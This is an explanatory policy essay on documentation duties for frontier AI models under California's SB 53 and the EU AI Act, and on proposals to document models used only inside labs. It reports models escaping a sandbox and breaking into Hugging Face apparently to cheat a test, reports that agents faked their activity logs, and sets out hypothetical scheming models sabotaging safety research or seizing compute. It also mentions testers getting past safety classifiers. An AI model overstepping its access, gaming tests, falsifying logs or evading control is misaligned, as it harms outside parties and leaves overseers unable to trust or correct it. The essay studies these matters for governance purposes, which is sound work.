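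**Major update.** On 18 October Larkfield releases a retrained Heron that can operate a user's computer. California requires a new public report by that day if the model is "substantially modified", a term Larkfield defines in its own framework. If the change is material, the EU requires Larkfield to finish the new assessment and the updated Model Report before the release. Larkfield then has five business days after approving the report to share it with the AI Office. If it approves the report on Friday 15 October, the AI Office may not see it until 22 October, four days after customers get the new version.

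### The complaint about OpenAI's cards

Larkfield could meet all these dates and still face a complaint about what it had published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The complaint concerned the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI published cards for all three, but the cards did not assign the models to any of the risk tiers in its framework, which defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework also covers a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, but defines no tiers for it.

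OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework does not cover loss of control. The omission stood out because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, and because it had asked California in August to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026).

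The objection to the missing tier numbers is the weaker part of the complaint. In the framework, OpenAI commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promises to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches", but does not expressly promise a number for each category. Harmful manipulation is also not one of California's catastrophic risks.

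The Astra card's lack of an explicit loss-of-control assessment is harder to justify, because SB 53 lists evading a developer's control as a risk. If OpenAI assessed that risk under its framework, it had to publish a summary by launch. If it didn't assess the risk, it may have failed to follow the framework, which is itself a violation. OpenAI's best answer would be that the card's alignment tests are such an assessment under another name, but readers would then have to work out which tests correspond to which promise.

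OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February, when the Midas Project alleged that it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's own rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but admitted that the wording of its rules was "ambiguous". Such wording matters under SB 53 because large developers write many of the rules that the attorney general can enforce against them.

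## Do models used only inside a lab need documentation?

Developers have few clear duties to document a model that only their own staff use, apart from California's confidential summaries and whatever the disputed wording of the AI Act requires. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Stix and colleagues that Apollo Research published in April 2025, makes a detailed case for doing more. It proposes that developers write a model card but share it with only a few readers.

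### Apollo Research's argument

The argument begins with the claim that companies use their most capable models internally first. Stix and colleagues give two commercial reasons to expect more of this. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do their job may be worth more in-house than as a product. Second, selling access to its best model would help a company's competitors catch up, which matters more if the first company to build human-level AI takes most of the market.

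They also argue that internal models may have fewer safeguards and wider access than public ones. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so a company's own engineers have a reason to work without them. An internal model might also be able to change the company's code, its training data or the systems that monitor it. They admit that this part is speculative, because outsiders knew very little about how companies used their models internally.

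Such models could speed up AI research. To illustrate this, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a year later developers need only a third of the computing power for the same result. If an internal model raised the yearly gain to ninefold, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, since the square root of nine is three. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would require a 27-fold gain each year and would shorten the wait to four months. The numbers are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues worry that each improved model could help to build the next.

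If these premises are right, an internal model could harm society before anyone releases it. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In the first, the company loses control of a model that secretly pursues its own goals, which researchers call scheming. The model helps to build its successors and uses that role to sabotage safety research or acquire computing power, until staff can no longer stop it. In the second, a few people at the company use an obedient model to gain enormous economic or political power, perhaps enough to overthrow an elected government. Outsiders might not notice, because software improvements don't require new data centres.

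Stix and colleagues point to industries in which American regulators oversee dangerous products before they go on sale. A laboratory must register with the health department before it can possess certain pathogens, and a pesticide maker needs a permit to test a new product. A chemical company researching small quantities of a new substance has a lighter duty, which is the closest parallel to a card for internal models. It must assess the health risks and inform anyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its own employees. But Stix and colleagues deliberately picked cases in which regulators already oversee use before sale, so the comparison shows that such rules can work but is little evidence of how common they are.

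### Who would get the card

Stix and colleagues recommend that a developer prepare a model card or system card before deploying a model internally. The developer should share it with at least the staff allowed to use the model and selected government agencies. Staff need the card because an engineer who starts coding with a new model may not know what the testers found. Agencies would also receive other information, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and the company's rules on who may use the model. Stix and colleagues suggest that agencies could veto certain decisions in high-stakes cases.

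Apollo's report proposes giving the general public "minimal or only high-level information", partly to avoid encouraging companies to race each other. A company might publish its safety procedures for internal models, for example, and say who sits on the board that oversees them. So the report does not call for companies to publish internal cards. This is a reasonable compromise if the agencies have enough expertise to question what they receive, because independent researchers couldn't do it for them.

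### Evidence for the premises

GPT-4 was inside OpenAI for six months, some of which were spent on safety testing, and Mythos Preview was inside Anthropic for six weeks. Both cases fit the first premise. Delaney and colleagues conclude that these internal periods have become shorter, contrary to what Apollo expected.

A shorter period of internal use can matter more if the model is more useful. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average. That doesn't mean research went four times as fast, because experiments still take computing time, but it makes the premise about AI research much less speculative than it was in 2025. Most people still couldn't use the model after it was announced, because Anthropic considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release.

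### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an internal test at OpenAI harmed another company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts how OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible.

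The break-in confirmed that a model can harm outsiders before its release, and that companies sometimes run internal models with fewer safeguards. It is weaker evidence for Apollo's scenario of lost control, since the models were cheating on a test and showed no sign of a long-term plan. They were also being evaluated, which may not count as internal deployment, so a rule requiring a card when staff started using a model for their work might not yet have applied to the unreleased one. A card would not have kept the models contained, but it could have prompted a government agency to ask how OpenAI was securing its tests.

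Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a critical safety incident that developers must report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office gave little legal explanation, but a spokesperson said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

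In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already explained in July why the law might not apply. The law defines four kinds of critical incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass death or a billion dollars of damage. In the other, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought greater risk was the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

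Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's wording better than the simpler explanation in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after Snow's testimony, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case that the models deceived OpenAI, but the law would still require evidence of greater catastrophic risk.

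OpenAI also set the limits of that investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or its response. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards led to the break-in (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The lawsuit could reveal more, but too late to help a regulator prevent the break-in.

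### What OpenAI and Senator Wiener asked for

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face case closely fits that description. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. These changes would make a developer more likely to notice an escape, but would not require it to document a model before staff use it.

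Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. In early September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. Third parties would verify the agreement, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a press release from Wiener's office. The legislators did not ask for internal cards either, but it is hard to see how anyone could verify a slowdown without some record of the models each company has in-house.

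Arnold and Llerena are closer to Apollo's position. They want transparency laws to focus less on deployment and to give governments regular information about models that the public can't use.

### Objections and replies

A report on internal models could reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as a new training run long before launch or how a company divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries or delayed information, and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. Confidential reporting would mostly resolve the problem, though leaks are still possible. Public summaries are a less convincing solution, because a summary vague enough to protect a company's strategy may also conceal a jump in capability. Charnock and colleagues also concede that competitors might speed up their own internal research if they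 learned that a company was shifting computing power to such research.

Publishing how a company monitors its models could help people, or a misaligned model, look for ways around the monitoring. But secrecy also makes mistakes in the monitoring harder to find. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could let him do this without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

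Apollo would give the card to staff, but Delaney and colleagues consider malicious employees one of the two main threats from internal models, along with misbehaviour by the models themselves. They would therefore describe the defences against such employees only to regulators. A company could follow both recommendations by giving staff a version that covers the model's abilities and known faults but not how the company watches its employees.

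One objection to documenting internal models is the cost, since the benchmarks that best measure a model's ability to do AI research need a lot of computing power and careful setup. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers already run these benchmarks for public releases, and Delaney and colleagues would generally limit reports to the most capable or riskiest internal model. A large developer seems able to afford that. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, is worried about smaller developers. He argued that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" against competitors if the law eventually covered more companies, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Most of the expense of those proposals would come from monitoring and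 security, and a reporting requirement could exempt small companies, as several of SB 53's duties do.

A company may search less thoroughly for problems if it has to report what it finds. Arnold and Llerena agree that a law encourages this if companies must report only on the assessments they choose to make. They would set minimum standards for the assessments and let companies combine and anonymise their reports. The minimum standards seem more useful, because few companies build frontier models and a regulator could often guess which one wrote an anonymous report.

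Requiring documentation first could also delay safety researchers, who need to study a model early. A developer could give a small team access before the documentation is ready. This would fit Apollo's suggestion that different teams should have different levels of access. But the Hugging Face break-in began during this kind of early testing, so the team would still need strict security rules.

### When an internal report would be due

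Apollo's remedy requires a date on which internal deployment begins, but there may be no such date. A company may give more employees access to a model each week while still training it and connecting it to new tools. Kwon and Casper's worry about assessments going out of date applies here, because a card written for the first ten users may be wrong by the time a thousand have access.

Two proposals from 2026 make it easier to identify when documentation is due. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock and colleagues want benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

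| Proposal | When it is due | Content | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Ahead of internal deployment | A card on the model's abilities and the safety work done on it | Staff who use the model; selected government agencies |
| Delaney and colleagues | When a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use | The case that the model is safe to use, with evidence on misbehaviour by AI and by employees | Regulators; possibly a public summary of the part on AI misbehaviour |
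| Charnock and colleagues | At each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner | Benchmark scores, alongside other disclosures about internal use | The public for summaries; regulators and trusted outsiders for details |

A 90-day reporting schedule alone would not be enough. Mythos Preview was in internal use for only 42 days before Anthropic announced it, so the whole period could have fallen between two reports. GPT-4's six months would have included at least one report. A requirement to report major changes would have covered Mythos Preview from the start, but a company could avoid it by improving a model in many small steps and calling none of them major. Charnock and colleagues address both problems by combining the schedule with the requirement to report major changes.

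Delaney and colleagues, however, ask for more useful content. A regulator can't learn from a benchmark score what a model can access or why the company thinks it is safe, and Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may soon reach the maximum score on the benchmarks they recommend. Charnock and colleagues also ask for information such as how long models work without human direction and how many employees have access, but they apply the 90-day limit only to the scores. The best arrangement would probably be a full report for each large jump in capability or risk, with a short update every three months. California's summaries already follow roughly that schedule, so the updates would add little work.

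### What developers do voluntarily

Some developers already disclose more about internal models than the law clearly requires. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security. Anthropic publishes risk reports that discuss, among other things, whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Delaney and colleagues based many of their recommendations on these reports. For one report, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions.

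Anthropic and OpenAI have also let government testers in Britain and the United States try non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that help block misuse. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways past these filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

A company that discloses voluntarily can decide how much outsiders see, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. Arnold and Llerena write that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. That gives a developer a reason to keep quiet, though the reason would be weaker if its competitors had to disclose the same things.
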